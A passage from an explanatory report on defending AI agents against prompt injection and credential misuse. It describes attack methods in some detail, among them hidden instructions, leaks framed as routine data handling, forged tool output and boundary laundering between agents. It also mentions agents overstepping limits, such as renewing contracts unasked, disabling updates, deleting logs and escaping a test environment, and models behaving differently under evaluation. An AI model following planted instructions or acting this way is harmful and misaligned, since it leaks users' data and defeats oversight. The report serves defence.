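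Legitimate companies have used the technique too. Besides the 31 companies that Microsoft caught planting memories, Alibaba Cloud sent visiting AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), this was an anti-abuse measure, and the company says it will stop. Whatever the motive, a bank whose agent visited the site could have leaked data.

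### The August 2026 reports of criminal tools

In August 2026, several news sites reported that criminals had started using indirect prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) cites research that the email security firm Proofpoint published in late July, but that research does not fully support the headline.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* documents advertising on closed criminal forums for tools that produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Several samples used the familiar trick of white text on a white background. The calendar tool may be the most useful to criminals, because an invitation can appear in an employee's calendar before she accepts it, and an agent that summarises her day would then read it.

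Other samples were crude. One PDF contained a plain instruction to send all spreadsheets to an email address, placed where an agent might never read it. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental, and told Cybersecurity Dive that it had found no specific attacks that used them. Proofpoint sells protection against malicious email, so it had good reason to report any such attacks it saw.

The Cybersecurity Dive article also covers a report by another security firm, Trellix, on AI tools that plan ransomware attacks or help malware avoid detection. Those tools help criminals attack ordinary systems, not plant instructions for a victim's agent, so counting them as injection tools would overstate the market for injection tools.

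Proofpoint attributes the lack of attacks to the fact that deceiving people still works well, which gives criminals little reason to change their methods. This fits Verizon's figures on how breaches begin. It also suggests that attacks may become more common. Criminals will have more reason to switch as more agents can read email and make payments, and a $150 subscription spares them the work of writing the attacks.

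Some attacks may already have happened unnoticed, since the agent's answers and logs can look normal. But criminals who extort money with stolen data have to tell the victim they have it, and a supplier whose payment went to a thief will ask where it is. If successful injections were common, some should have come to light in these ways by now.

Firms can find such attacks more easily afterwards if they keep a copy of the outside text each agent reads and a record of the actions it takes next. When researchers publish a new attack, the firm can search its records for the same wording. The copies would contain customers' letters and other private data, so the firm would have to protect them as carefully as the originals and delete them after a set period.

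## System designs that limit what injected instructions can do

To prevent damage from injected instructions, a firm can filter the text that reaches the model, choose a better-trained model, or build the system so that a model that follows those instructions can do little harm. The first two are the easiest to adopt because the rest of the agent stays the same.

### Filters and trained resistance

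Injection filters, like the classifier that EchoLeak got past, look for text that resembles a planted instruction. Choi and colleagues tested one of these filters, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, and it caught 326 of 935 planted instructions (35%).

Developers often report much better results for their own defences, but many test against a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

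The newest models resist injection better than those of 2025, so 90% is probably too pessimistic for a current agent. A firm that buys a filter should still ask whether the testers knew how it worked and could keep changing their attacks. A filter is cheap and stops crude attacks, so it is worth having if nothing important depends on it alone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly states that advisory checks "should never be the only protection" against actions that must not happen automatically.

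### The same leak in different words

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, measured how much an attack's success depends on its wording. They gave an agent an invented secret and a rule that it could send the secret only to one trusted server, then asked it to summarise a web page. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret when the page was clean and leaked it when the page contained planted text.

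GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, never leaked the secret in response to ten fairly obvious kinds of attack. When the planted text presented the leak as routine data handling, for example by calling the secret a checksum that had to go with the summary, GPT-4o leaked it in 31.9% of 160 trials. A second run with the same settings gave 40%, so small differences between the study's figures mean little.

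Success rates for five versions of the checksum request ranged from 0% to 100%. An attacker who tried three of them would have had a 96% chance that at least one worked. Inventing a new pretext that worked was much harder, and 13 new ones failed in all 130 trials. A working template is therefore valuable to an attacker, who can reuse it with small changes.

Rahman and Kim then compared several defences. They tested the written rules on GPT-4o and the others on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B:

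| Defence | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against disclosing the secret "in any form", with examples | 31.9% | 0% |
| The same rule without "in any form" | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injection | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| Allow-list of destinations | 21.2% | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 21.2% | 0% |

The broad rule worked in all 120 trials, but removing one phrase made it fail in almost half. A firm that relies on such a rule assumes that the model will interpret the phrase correctly in every new situation. SecAlign stopped the plain injections it was designed for, so its failure here suggests that the training doesn't carry over to requests that look like part of the task.

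With the allow-list, software outside the model blocks anything sent to a server that isn't on the list, however persuasive the planted text is. The 0% leak rate follows from how the test defines a leak, so it is hardly an experimental finding, but it is the guarantee a firm wants. In the planner and reader design, one model chooses the action without seeing the page, and another reads the page without having the secret. This design kept 90% of the agent's usefulness, though that figure comes from only ten summaries.

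Checking the content of outgoing messages was less reliable. Software that searched for the secret barely helped when the planted text included an instruction to encode the secret first. A better version could reverse the encodings its developers had expected, but it missed the secret every time a new encoding was used.

An allow-list works this well only if the agent needs few destinations and none of them passes data on. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got data out through permitted Microsoft services that contacted other servers. The bank's support agent must write to thousands of customers, but the bank could have its mail system accept only the address on file for the customer whose case is open. A customer who writes from a new address would then get the answer at the old one, a minor inconvenience compared with the benefit of blocking replies to strangers.

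### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends the separation of planner and reader to tasks with many steps. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023 (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). In CaMeL, a privileged model plans the work but sees only the user's request and other trusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and checks each action against the firm's policies.

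Suppose a hospital's procurement officer tells an agent to send the cleaning contract to the address in Dana's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model writes a short program based on the request alone. The program fetches Dana's latest email, extracts an address from it, fetches the contract and sends the contract to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it with its source and the people allowed to read it. The privileged model never sees the text.
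3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and asks for one email address.
4. The quarantined model returns an address. The interpreter stores it with a label showing that it came from an outside email.
5. The interpreter fetches the contract, which has its own label listing who may read it.
6. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy. If the address belongs to someone who may read the contract, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter refuses, and the hospital's software could ask the officer to confirm the address.

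If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward every contract to a stranger, the quarantined model may treat it as genuine, but that model has no tool for sending email. The program contains only one sending step, and the attacker can't add another because the privileged model wrote the program before the agent opened the email.

The hidden paragraph could instead get the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as Dana's, and the program would then run as planned but with the wrong recipient. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so the hospital depends on the label and the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which planted text cannot change an email's subject or body, but the recipient's address is still marked untrusted because it came from an email.

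### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

The original tests of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests by other researchers confirmed the security result but found a larger drop in tasks completed.

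The newest study, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), tested five models in systems where one agent assigns work to others. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded. When each agent ran CaMeL separately, the average fell to 0.2%, and an improved version reduced it to zero. Each model faced 949 attacks in each setup, so even with no successful attacks, a model's true rate could be as high as about 0.4%.

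Almost all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which probably means the attacks were too weak to test it. The better reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is that CaMeL separates planning from reading, so its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at writing plans, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

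The privileged model has to write the whole program before seeing any results, so it needs to know in advance what each tool will return. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions. A firm would have to do the same, but only once for each tool.

Other requests can't be planned in advance. If the procurement officer asks the agent to "deal with Dana's email", nobody can write the steps without knowing what Dana wants. The bank's support agent has this problem with every customer. One solution is to have the quarantined model sort each email into one of ten common request types, with a fixed procedure for each. An attacker could then get the wrong procedure to run but couldn't add a new one. Unusual requests would go to an employee, as they do in many call centres.

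### Several agents, longer plans and computer screens

The attacks that still succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately all exploited the same gap, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. Both the coordinator and the database agent treated the instruction as data, but the coordinator included it in its message to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it followed the planted instruction too and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

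The improved version, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into trusted instructions and a separate set of values that the receiving agent's planner can't see. The interpreter doesn't allow anything from a tool into the instructions. This protection lowered the task completion rate by 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. It is worth this loss for a firm whose agents assign work to each other, because securing each agent separately leaves a known attack route open.

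Nikolaou and colleagues improve CaMeL in another way, by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software converts the plan into a map of every path it could take and tests each path against the firm's rules. One of their rules for payments is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule requires that whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes the violation to the privileged model, which can revise the plan. Under a similar rule for email, the software would reject the plan for the cleaning contract before it ran, because the recipient's address comes from an email. The officer could then supply the address before the agent did any work. The software treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

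Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner can't predict what will appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL that writes plans with many branches for different situations. Planted text can't add actions to such a plan, but in an attack called branch steering, a fake button can lead the agent down a harmful branch already in the plan.

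*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting each branch of an agent's plan in advance to certain websites and tools. This makes a fake button less dangerous, since the agent can't follow it to a site outside those limits. If a task depends on a critical value that no authorised source can supply, such as an account number, the system asks the user while still planning.

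### AttriGuard tests what caused an action

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of CaMeL's drawbacks by letting the agent read outside text and plan as it goes. It checks whether the agent would have made each tool call without the instructions in that text.

Suppose the bank's support agent reads an email about an overdraft fee, and a planted paragraph tells it to look up another customer. The agent proposes looking up both the customer who wrote and the other customer. AttriGuard then reruns the step with a version of the email that keeps the facts but weakens anything that could act as a command. In the rerun, the agent still proposes looking up the customer who wrote, because the employee's request requires it, but it no longer proposes the other lookup, so AttriGuard blocks that one.

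The two runs must differ only in the outside text, so AttriGuard gives the second run the same record of earlier steps as the first. This keeps small differences in planning from building up. AttriGuard also tries several versions of the text, from lightly to heavily edited, because light editing may leave a command in place and heavy editing may remove facts the agent needs. When it compares the runs, it looks for tool calls with the same meaning, since a model rarely words everything the same way twice.

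In tests with four models, AttriGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set. It reduced the agents' usefulness by about 3% and roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed. He et al. found that CaMeL also stopped every attack, but it reduced usefulness by about 20% and made the models process five times as much text.

AttriGuard's developers also tested it against automated attackers that could study it and adapt, using a method based on that of Nasr and colleagues. The attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for other leading defences. Most filters do much worse, but the developers ran this test themselves, and they acknowledge that it offers no proof of security. A bank could reasonably use AttriGuard for an agent that drafts replies, but it should want a firmer guarantee before letting an agent send payments.

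AttriGuard also doesn't cover cases where the user lets outside text decide the critical detail. In the cleaning contract case, the officer asked the agent to use whatever address the email contained. If an attacker wrote the email, the agent would be following the officer's request by sending the attacker the contract. CaMeL can still stop this if the hospital's policy limits who may receive contracts.

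### False data without any instruction

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. The attacker plants text that imitates the format of a tool's results, so that the model mistakes part of the attacker's message for information from the tool.

If the hospital's agent fetched a week of emails to find Dana's, a stranger's message among them could contain text that looks like a second email, with Dana's name as the sender and a new address. The mail software would correctly treat this as one message from a stranger. But a language model doesn't apply formatting rules strictly, and may treat it as two emails even when the imitation is inexact. The agent would then carry out the officer's request using the attacker's address.

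Choi and colleagues used this method against three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer asked for a fix recommended by a project's maintainer, and a stranger's comment appeared to come from that maintainer. The agents were willing to run the stranger's command if the developer approved it, but when they asked for approval, they said the maintainer had suggested it.

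In a test based on AgentDojo, 108 such attacks gave these results with GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which limits tools by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 did not catch any of the 108, because it looks for instructions and they contained none. The random codes work because an attacker can't predict them and so can't put the right one in a forged field. OpenAI's Atlas browser already uses a similar method for the buttons and links on a web page, which protected it from an attack that worked on three other browser agents. Random codes are a good defence that takes few resources, but they don't help when the agent adds up a whole list that includes a false entry from the attacker.

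CaMeL's separation of planner and reader did not stop every attack by itself. With no policies, 25.0% of the attacks succeeded because the quarantined model extracted false values and the program used them. With CaMeL's normal tracking, 23.1% still succeeded because a bug removed the labels from some values. The strict version also tracks indirect influence, such as when an email determines which branch of the program runs. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks.

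That loss is much larger than the one Peters-Gill and colleagues measured, partly because they ran CaMeL without policies. Their figures therefore show the loss from separating planning from reading, while those of Choi and colleagues also include the loss from tracking and restricting data. A hospital that applies strict tracking everywhere to protect against false addresses should expect a loss closer to the higher figure. Applying it only to payments, outgoing files and changes to access rights would probably preserve much more of the agent's usefulness.

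Even perfect tracking of where information came from can't establish whether it is true. If an attacker takes over Dana's real mailbox and sends a new bank account number, the label will correctly show that the number came from her mailbox, so someone still has to phone her to confirm it.

### Someone has to write the policies

A policy for one tool can be simple, but an enterprise agent may have dozens of tools, and each needs rules about who can receive its data and which sources to trust. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests that CaMeL write its plans in a language designed for security instead of a restricted form of Python. Labels would then be part of the language, which could catch some mistakes before a plan runs. The firm would still have to decide which rules it needs.

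OpenAI gives an example in which payment rules are not enough. An invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to expire and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The payment rules allow the renewal because the supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit. But renewing a contract is a new legal commitment, and nobody gave the agent that task. The firm would need a separate rule that sends new commitments to a person.

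### Meta's Rule of Two

A firm that can't write detailed policies for every tool can start with a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent.

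The rule is based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers changes to records, so it applies even to an agent that cannot send data out.

The bank's support agent reads strangers' emails and customers' accounts, so under this rule an employee must approve its replies. The bank could run a second agent, without access to any account, to answer general questions about fees. That agent could reply on its own, because a planted instruction could not make it leak private data. Meta gives the example of an internal coding agent that can change live systems unattended, as long as it reads only material from trusted authors.

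An agent can also switch to a different combination of capabilities during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files. Text from the web would remain in the agent's context, however, and could still misdirect its work on those files.

Meta treats a new session as a fresh start, but a session that reads the agent's memory may also be processing untrusted input.

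The rule also relies heavily on user approval, which Meta admits can fail when a user confirms without reading. Choi and colleagues found a worse problem in Claude's browser extension, which asked permission to click something on a page without saying what, so even a careful user couldn't have made a good decision. An approval request should name the action, the recipient and the source of any critical detail. The software should take this information from its own records, because the model's explanation may already contain false details supplied by the attacker.

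### Which designs are in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, the closest commercial equivalent to CaMeL's labels. FIDES is an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework for developers. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before a tool runs. By default, it also hides untrusted text from the main model and has a second model without tools read it. If an action breaks a rule, FIDES can block it or ask a person whether to allow it.

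If a developer forgets to label a source, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, which is the wrong default for a security feature. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should change this default. The labels can also be too restrictive. Once the main model has read an untrusted email, FIDES treats the rest of the session as untrusted unless the developer removes the email, so a support agent could need approval for almost every sensitive action.

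More detailed labels can reduce the number of approvals. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked about them. An answer based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the answer to Marco on its own, though it could if Priya had copied Marco into her email. This restriction prevents honest mistakes as well as attacks. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental version of these checks, but they don't yet cover all its tools.

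Google uses a simpler check for the agent in its Chrome browser. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, judges whether each proposed action fits the user's goal. Google says the design was partly inspired by CaMeL. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a description of the action and can veto it. Text on a web page therefore can't reach the critic directly, but the critic is still a model, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed rule. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task.

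ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode removes some of the ways data can leave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing uses only saved copies of pages, so ChatGPT sends no live requests to outside websites. The mode also limits or turns off images in answers, file downloads, live connectors and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. Developers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can set a list of domains the agent may access.

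Lockdown Mode would suit a hospital executive who uses ChatGPT to analyse confidential files, but not an employee who needs ChatGPT to work in other applications. OpenAI warns that planted text in a saved page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Administrators can allow particular applications and particular actions within them, so a hospital could let ChatGPT read its calendar but not send invitations to outsiders.

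## Guidance from six national cyber agencies on agents' privileges

CaMeL and similar designs limit what planted text can do, but they offer little protection against someone who steals an agent's credential or poses as its user. The harm such a person can do depends on the access the firm has given the agent. Six national agencies published advice on this in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

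The advice is voluntary, unlike the rules of financial and health regulators. The agencies recommend more than 100 practices but don't rank them or include tests of how well they work. A firm with a small security team therefore has to decide for itself which to adopt first.

### Five kinds of risk

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | An example the agencies give |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its work needs, or an attacker uses its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not only its user's |
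| Design and configuration | The firm connects tools without reviewing them, or checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker moves from a support agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker misdirects it | An agent responsible for keeping systems running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | A fault in one agent or tool spreads to others | Agents accept another agent's invented output as true |
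| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents approve a wrong payment together, and the logs are in fragments |

These kinds of risk overlap in the agencies' scenario of the procurement agent, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool and then changes contracts and approves payments. The agent's broad access is a privilege risk, and reviewing that access only at launch is a design fault. Other agents have come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it, which is a structural risk. The attack is hard to trace because the logs show only a trusted agent at work.

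The scenario is invented, but its parts are realistic. Drift's credential also gave access to far more data than a website chat agent needed, and ServiceNow's example agent also acted under a trusted name. Most of the agencies' main controls correspond to one of several points where the firm could have interrupted the attack.

### A separate identity for each agent

The agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic identity. The firm creates a pair of keys for the agent, gives it the private key and enters the public key in a registry, along with the roles the agent may have. When the agent calls the payment system, both prove that they hold the right private keys, a method called mutual TLS. The payment system refuses any agent whose key is not in the registry. The firm also regularly compares the registry with the agents that are running, which would help it find the forgotten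 "ghost agents" that Kroll describes.

If each agent has its own key, a firm can cancel a stolen key without stopping the other agents. But many people currently share their own passwords with agents, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Others run an agent on their own computer under their own account. NIST warns that a firm then can't prove who carried out a transaction, which is a particular problem for payments and health information.

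An agent's key proves which agent is calling, but not whose instructions it is following. In the BodySnatcher attack, someone impersonating an administrator used a genuine agent, so a check on the agent's key would have succeeded. A genuine agent following an injected instruction would also pass the check. Separate identities are therefore most useful against thieves who try to use a stolen credential elsewhere, and for investigating attacks afterwards.

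The agencies also recommend that authorised commands carry a cryptographic signature. If an administrator's own device had to sign her requests, an impostor who knew only her email address could not have started ServiceNow's agent. A signature would not stop injected instructions, because the user's request to read the inbox would be genuine and signed.

Customers' own agents are a harder problem for banks. If a customer gives an agent her banking password, the bank can barely distinguish the agent from her and has no control over it. NIST reports that work on credentials tying an agent to its user is still at an early stage.

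### Credentials that open one record

The agencies advise that a credential should cover only the data and actions a job needs, and should expire when the job is done. An ordinary OAuth token is often too broad for this, since it might grant permission to "read patient records". NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which lets software request much more specific permission, such as to read one record for one claim.

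Suppose a health insurer's claims agent can reach 2,000,000 patient records. With a credential that opens all of them, an intruder might need very little time. The thieves in the Drift breach exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in under four minutes. If each credential instead opens only the record for the claim in hand, and the agent handles 50 claims an hour, an intruder who goes unnoticed for two hours can reach

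50 claims per hour × 2 hours × 1 record per claim = 100 records

That is 0.005% of the total. The result depends on four assumptions:

- Each claim needs only one patient's record.
- The intruder can't find earlier records in the agent's memory or logs.
- Each credential stops working when its claim is finished.
- The intruder can't obtain credentials for any other records.

The last assumption is the easiest to get wrong. If the issuing service grants a credential for whichever record the agent requests, an intruder who controls the agent can request one patient's record after another. At ten requests a second, the intruder could collect 72,000 records in two hours. The issuing service therefore has to look up the claim itself and confirm that it is open, that this agent is handling it and that the record belongs to the right patient. It should also refuse to issue many more than 50 credentials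 an hour.

Even with all these controls in place, the insurer has to remove an intruder quickly. If the agent ran day and night for 247 days, the average length of a breach in IBM's study, the intruder could reach up to 296,400 records, or about 15% of the total. Narrow credentials give the insurer time to notice a theft but don't help with detection.

The insurer would also lose a common way to find fraud, because an agent that sees one record at a time can't compare claims across patients. A separate system could make the comparison and give the agent only a risk score. This takes extra work to build, but it is worth doing to keep nearly two million records out of a thief's reach.

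A stolen credential is even less useful if the thief can't use it from another machine. NIST recommends DPoP for this, and finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September 2026 (NIST, 2026). The insurer also needs to be able to revoke tokens quickly, as the Drift breach showed.

### Checking every call and separating agents

In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent gets broad access when it starts, and its software stores that decision. The firm has connected a third-party scheduling tool without a proper review, and an attacker compromises it. Because nobody rechecks the agent's permissions, the agent can still use sensitive account functions on the attacker's behalf.

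The agencies' remedy is a central service that decides on each request. Before the claims agent opens a record, the record system sends the agent's identity, the action and the record number to this service, which approves or refuses the request under the current rules. If the insurer closes a claim at 10:05, a request for that patient's record at 10:06 fails. Every request has to wait for a decision, however, and a fault in the central service could stop all the firm's agents. The agencies advise that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Such stoppages would be a nuisance in a claims office, but a hospital would need a manual procedure ready before it relied on such a service for urgent care.

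These checks can also miss a harmful combination of permitted steps. A commenter on NIST's post points out that an agent can change tools or hand work to another agent, so each permission can be valid while the work as a whole no longer matches what the user authorised. For example, the claims agent may be allowed to open a patient's record and to email a clinic, but that doesn't mean it may email this record to that clinic. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES address this by following the data from step to step. NIST also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the original authorisation along a chain of agents and narrow it at each handover.

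Segmentation means dividing a system so that an attacker who gets into one part can't easily reach the rest. The agencies suggest giving agents separate roles, such as a "Reader" that gathers information and an "Actuator" that takes action. The insurer could use one agent to read medical records and another to make payments, with neither able to do the other's job. The paying agent should accept only a claim number and an amount. If it accepted free text, planted instructions could pass from one agent to the other, as they did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration.

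Agents should also be unable to change logs. In the agencies' example of the agent that installed updates and deleted firewall logs for an insider, this restriction alone would have preserved the logs, however the insider worded the request. Few agents have a legitimate reason to edit logs, so most firms could adopt the restriction immediately.

### Human approval and its weaknesses

The agencies recommend that a person approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also insist that the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker who misled it about a payment could also mislead it about whether the payment needed approval.

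Requiring approval protects less than it seems to, because people get used to giving it. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack on login systems in which a thief who has someone's password sends them repeated login prompts until they approve one. Users whose agents constantly ask for permission learn to click "allow" so that the work can continue. NIST gives no figures for how quickly this happens with agents.

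If an employee has to approve all 50 decisions the claims agent makes each hour, spending a minute on each takes 50 minutes and saves the insurer little of her time. She could finish in about four minutes by spending five seconds on each, but she wouldn't have time to read the files. If only large payments need approval, and one claim in 20 involves one, she gets two or three requests an hour and could spend ten minutes on each. Requiring fewer approvals would therefore protect the insurer better, provided it limited the damage from the other 95% of claims in some other way.

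The user can reduce the number of requests by approving a whole plan in advance. NIST calls this a "flight plan" and says AI companies are working on it. It would suit claims, which mostly follow the same steps, as long as software blocked any step outside the plan, but it would suit open-ended work much less.

Another risk comes from elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. NIST warns that the agent could also ask for a password, and an employee who answers its questions all day might type one in. Under the MCP standard, developers should not use the feature to request sensitive information, but someone who builds a malicious connector would ignore that rule. Firms should tell staff that no agent will ever ask for a password, just as banks tell customers that they will never ask for one by phone.

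For actions of moderate importance, the agencies suggest having several agents approve the action instead of a person. This saves people's time, but the same planted letter could easily mislead all the agents, since attacks that succeeded against the strongest model in the Gray Swan competition often worked on the others too. A second agent is more useful if it sees only the proposed action, not the letter, like the critic in Google's Chrome.

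### Logs that lead back to a person

The agencies recommend a single log for all of a firm's agents. It should record the tools each agent used, the information it retrieved, what it read from or wrote to memory, and any change to its privileges. Each entry also needs to name whoever requested the work, so that the action can be traced to a person. When an agent works overnight without a request, the entry could name the employee responsible for the agent.

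With such a log, the insurer could match every record the agent opened to a claim. A lookup without an open claim is suspicious even if it happens at a normal hour and pace. The agencies also recommend software that flags departures from an agent's usual behaviour. A fixed rule that compares lookups with claims would be a better alarm, and could shorten the two hours in the worked example to minutes.

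The agencies admit that logging agents is difficult. The logs are long and repetitive, and tools may do things that the firm's monitoring doesn't cover. The logs can also become a target, like the chats in McKinsey's Lilli. The insurer could reduce this danger by logging each record's number instead of its contents.

### Starting small and undoing mistakes

The agencies advise firms to introduce agents in stages and extend their access only as tests justify it. The insurer could first run its agent on old claims, then let it draft decisions for staff, and later let it pay small claims alone. If the agent performed badly at any stage, the insurer would take the extra access away.

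A pilot without incidents is good evidence that the agent can do the work, but not that it is secure, because attackers may not have noticed it yet. The agencies also warn that models may behave differently during evaluation. The insurer should therefore have testers attack the agent at every stage. It should also keep reviewing the access it has granted, since the firm in the procurement scenario went wrong by reviewing access only once.

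The agencies put reversibility ahead of efficiency. The insurer could hold each payment for a day and keep the earlier version of any record the agent changes. If staff can undo an action, they don't need to approve it beforehand, so reversibility also reduces consent fatigue. But a hospital can't undo a leak of patients' diagnoses, even if it can restore any that an attacker altered, so approvals and strict limits are most valuable for data that leaves the organisation.

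### Should firms keep agents away from sensitive work?

The agencies' most demanding advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They don't define either term, but patient records are sensitive by any ordinary definition. Read literally, this advice means the insurer should not use a claims agent at all, however well it controls the agent's access.

Most financial firms in the British survey had deployed agents, but very few gave them much autonomy, so they seem to follow the "low-risk" part of the advice. They may well not follow the "non-sensitive" part, because an agent that only drafts replies can still read every customer's account. The published results don't show how sensitive the data the agents could read was, so we can't tell how many firms depart from the advice.

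The guidance is not entirely consistent about restricting agents to low-risk tasks. The agencies first note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They then recommend special credentials and human approval for high-impact actions, which firms would hardly need if their agents did only low-risk work. In their conclusion, they advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that other tasks may follow. CISA (2026) left the restriction out of its summary of the main recommendations.

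The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also took a softer line in its own notice on 24 July, which advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". The directorate was responding to a test in which OpenAI's models, running without their usual safeguards, escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The directorate could have used this incident to argue for a stricter limit, so its softer wording suggests that it sees low-risk work as a starting point.

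The practical objection to the strict version is that firms want agents mainly for work that involves their own data. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, describes security chiefs who are trying to control agents with too much access while keeping them useful. A representative of Atsign, which makes identity software for agents, argued in a comment on NIST's post that people adopt bad practices because they are the fastest way to get an agent working. He thinks guidance can't change this and that the safe method has to become the easiest one. Atsign benefits from that argument, but Okta's finding that workers shared their logins with AI tools supports it. If a firm banned agents from all sensitive work, its staff might use them anyway, without any of the controls above.

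The agencies are cautious because they consider the relevant standards immature and believe that gaps in current tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, similarly told NIST that the identity systems agents depend on are "still maturing".

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It covers risks such as hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *OWASP Releases First Top 10 List Targeting Security Risks* (2025). The six agencies include the list among their recommended resources. It helps a firm identify risks but doesn't certify that the firm has dealt with them.

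NIST's work on agents is mostly unfinished. Its February 2026 concept paper on agent identity drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and NIST plans a project to demonstrate the methods. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, still describes the project as "potential" and asks for comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies must now use for AI.) NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists versions of its standard security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but only as proposals. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December.

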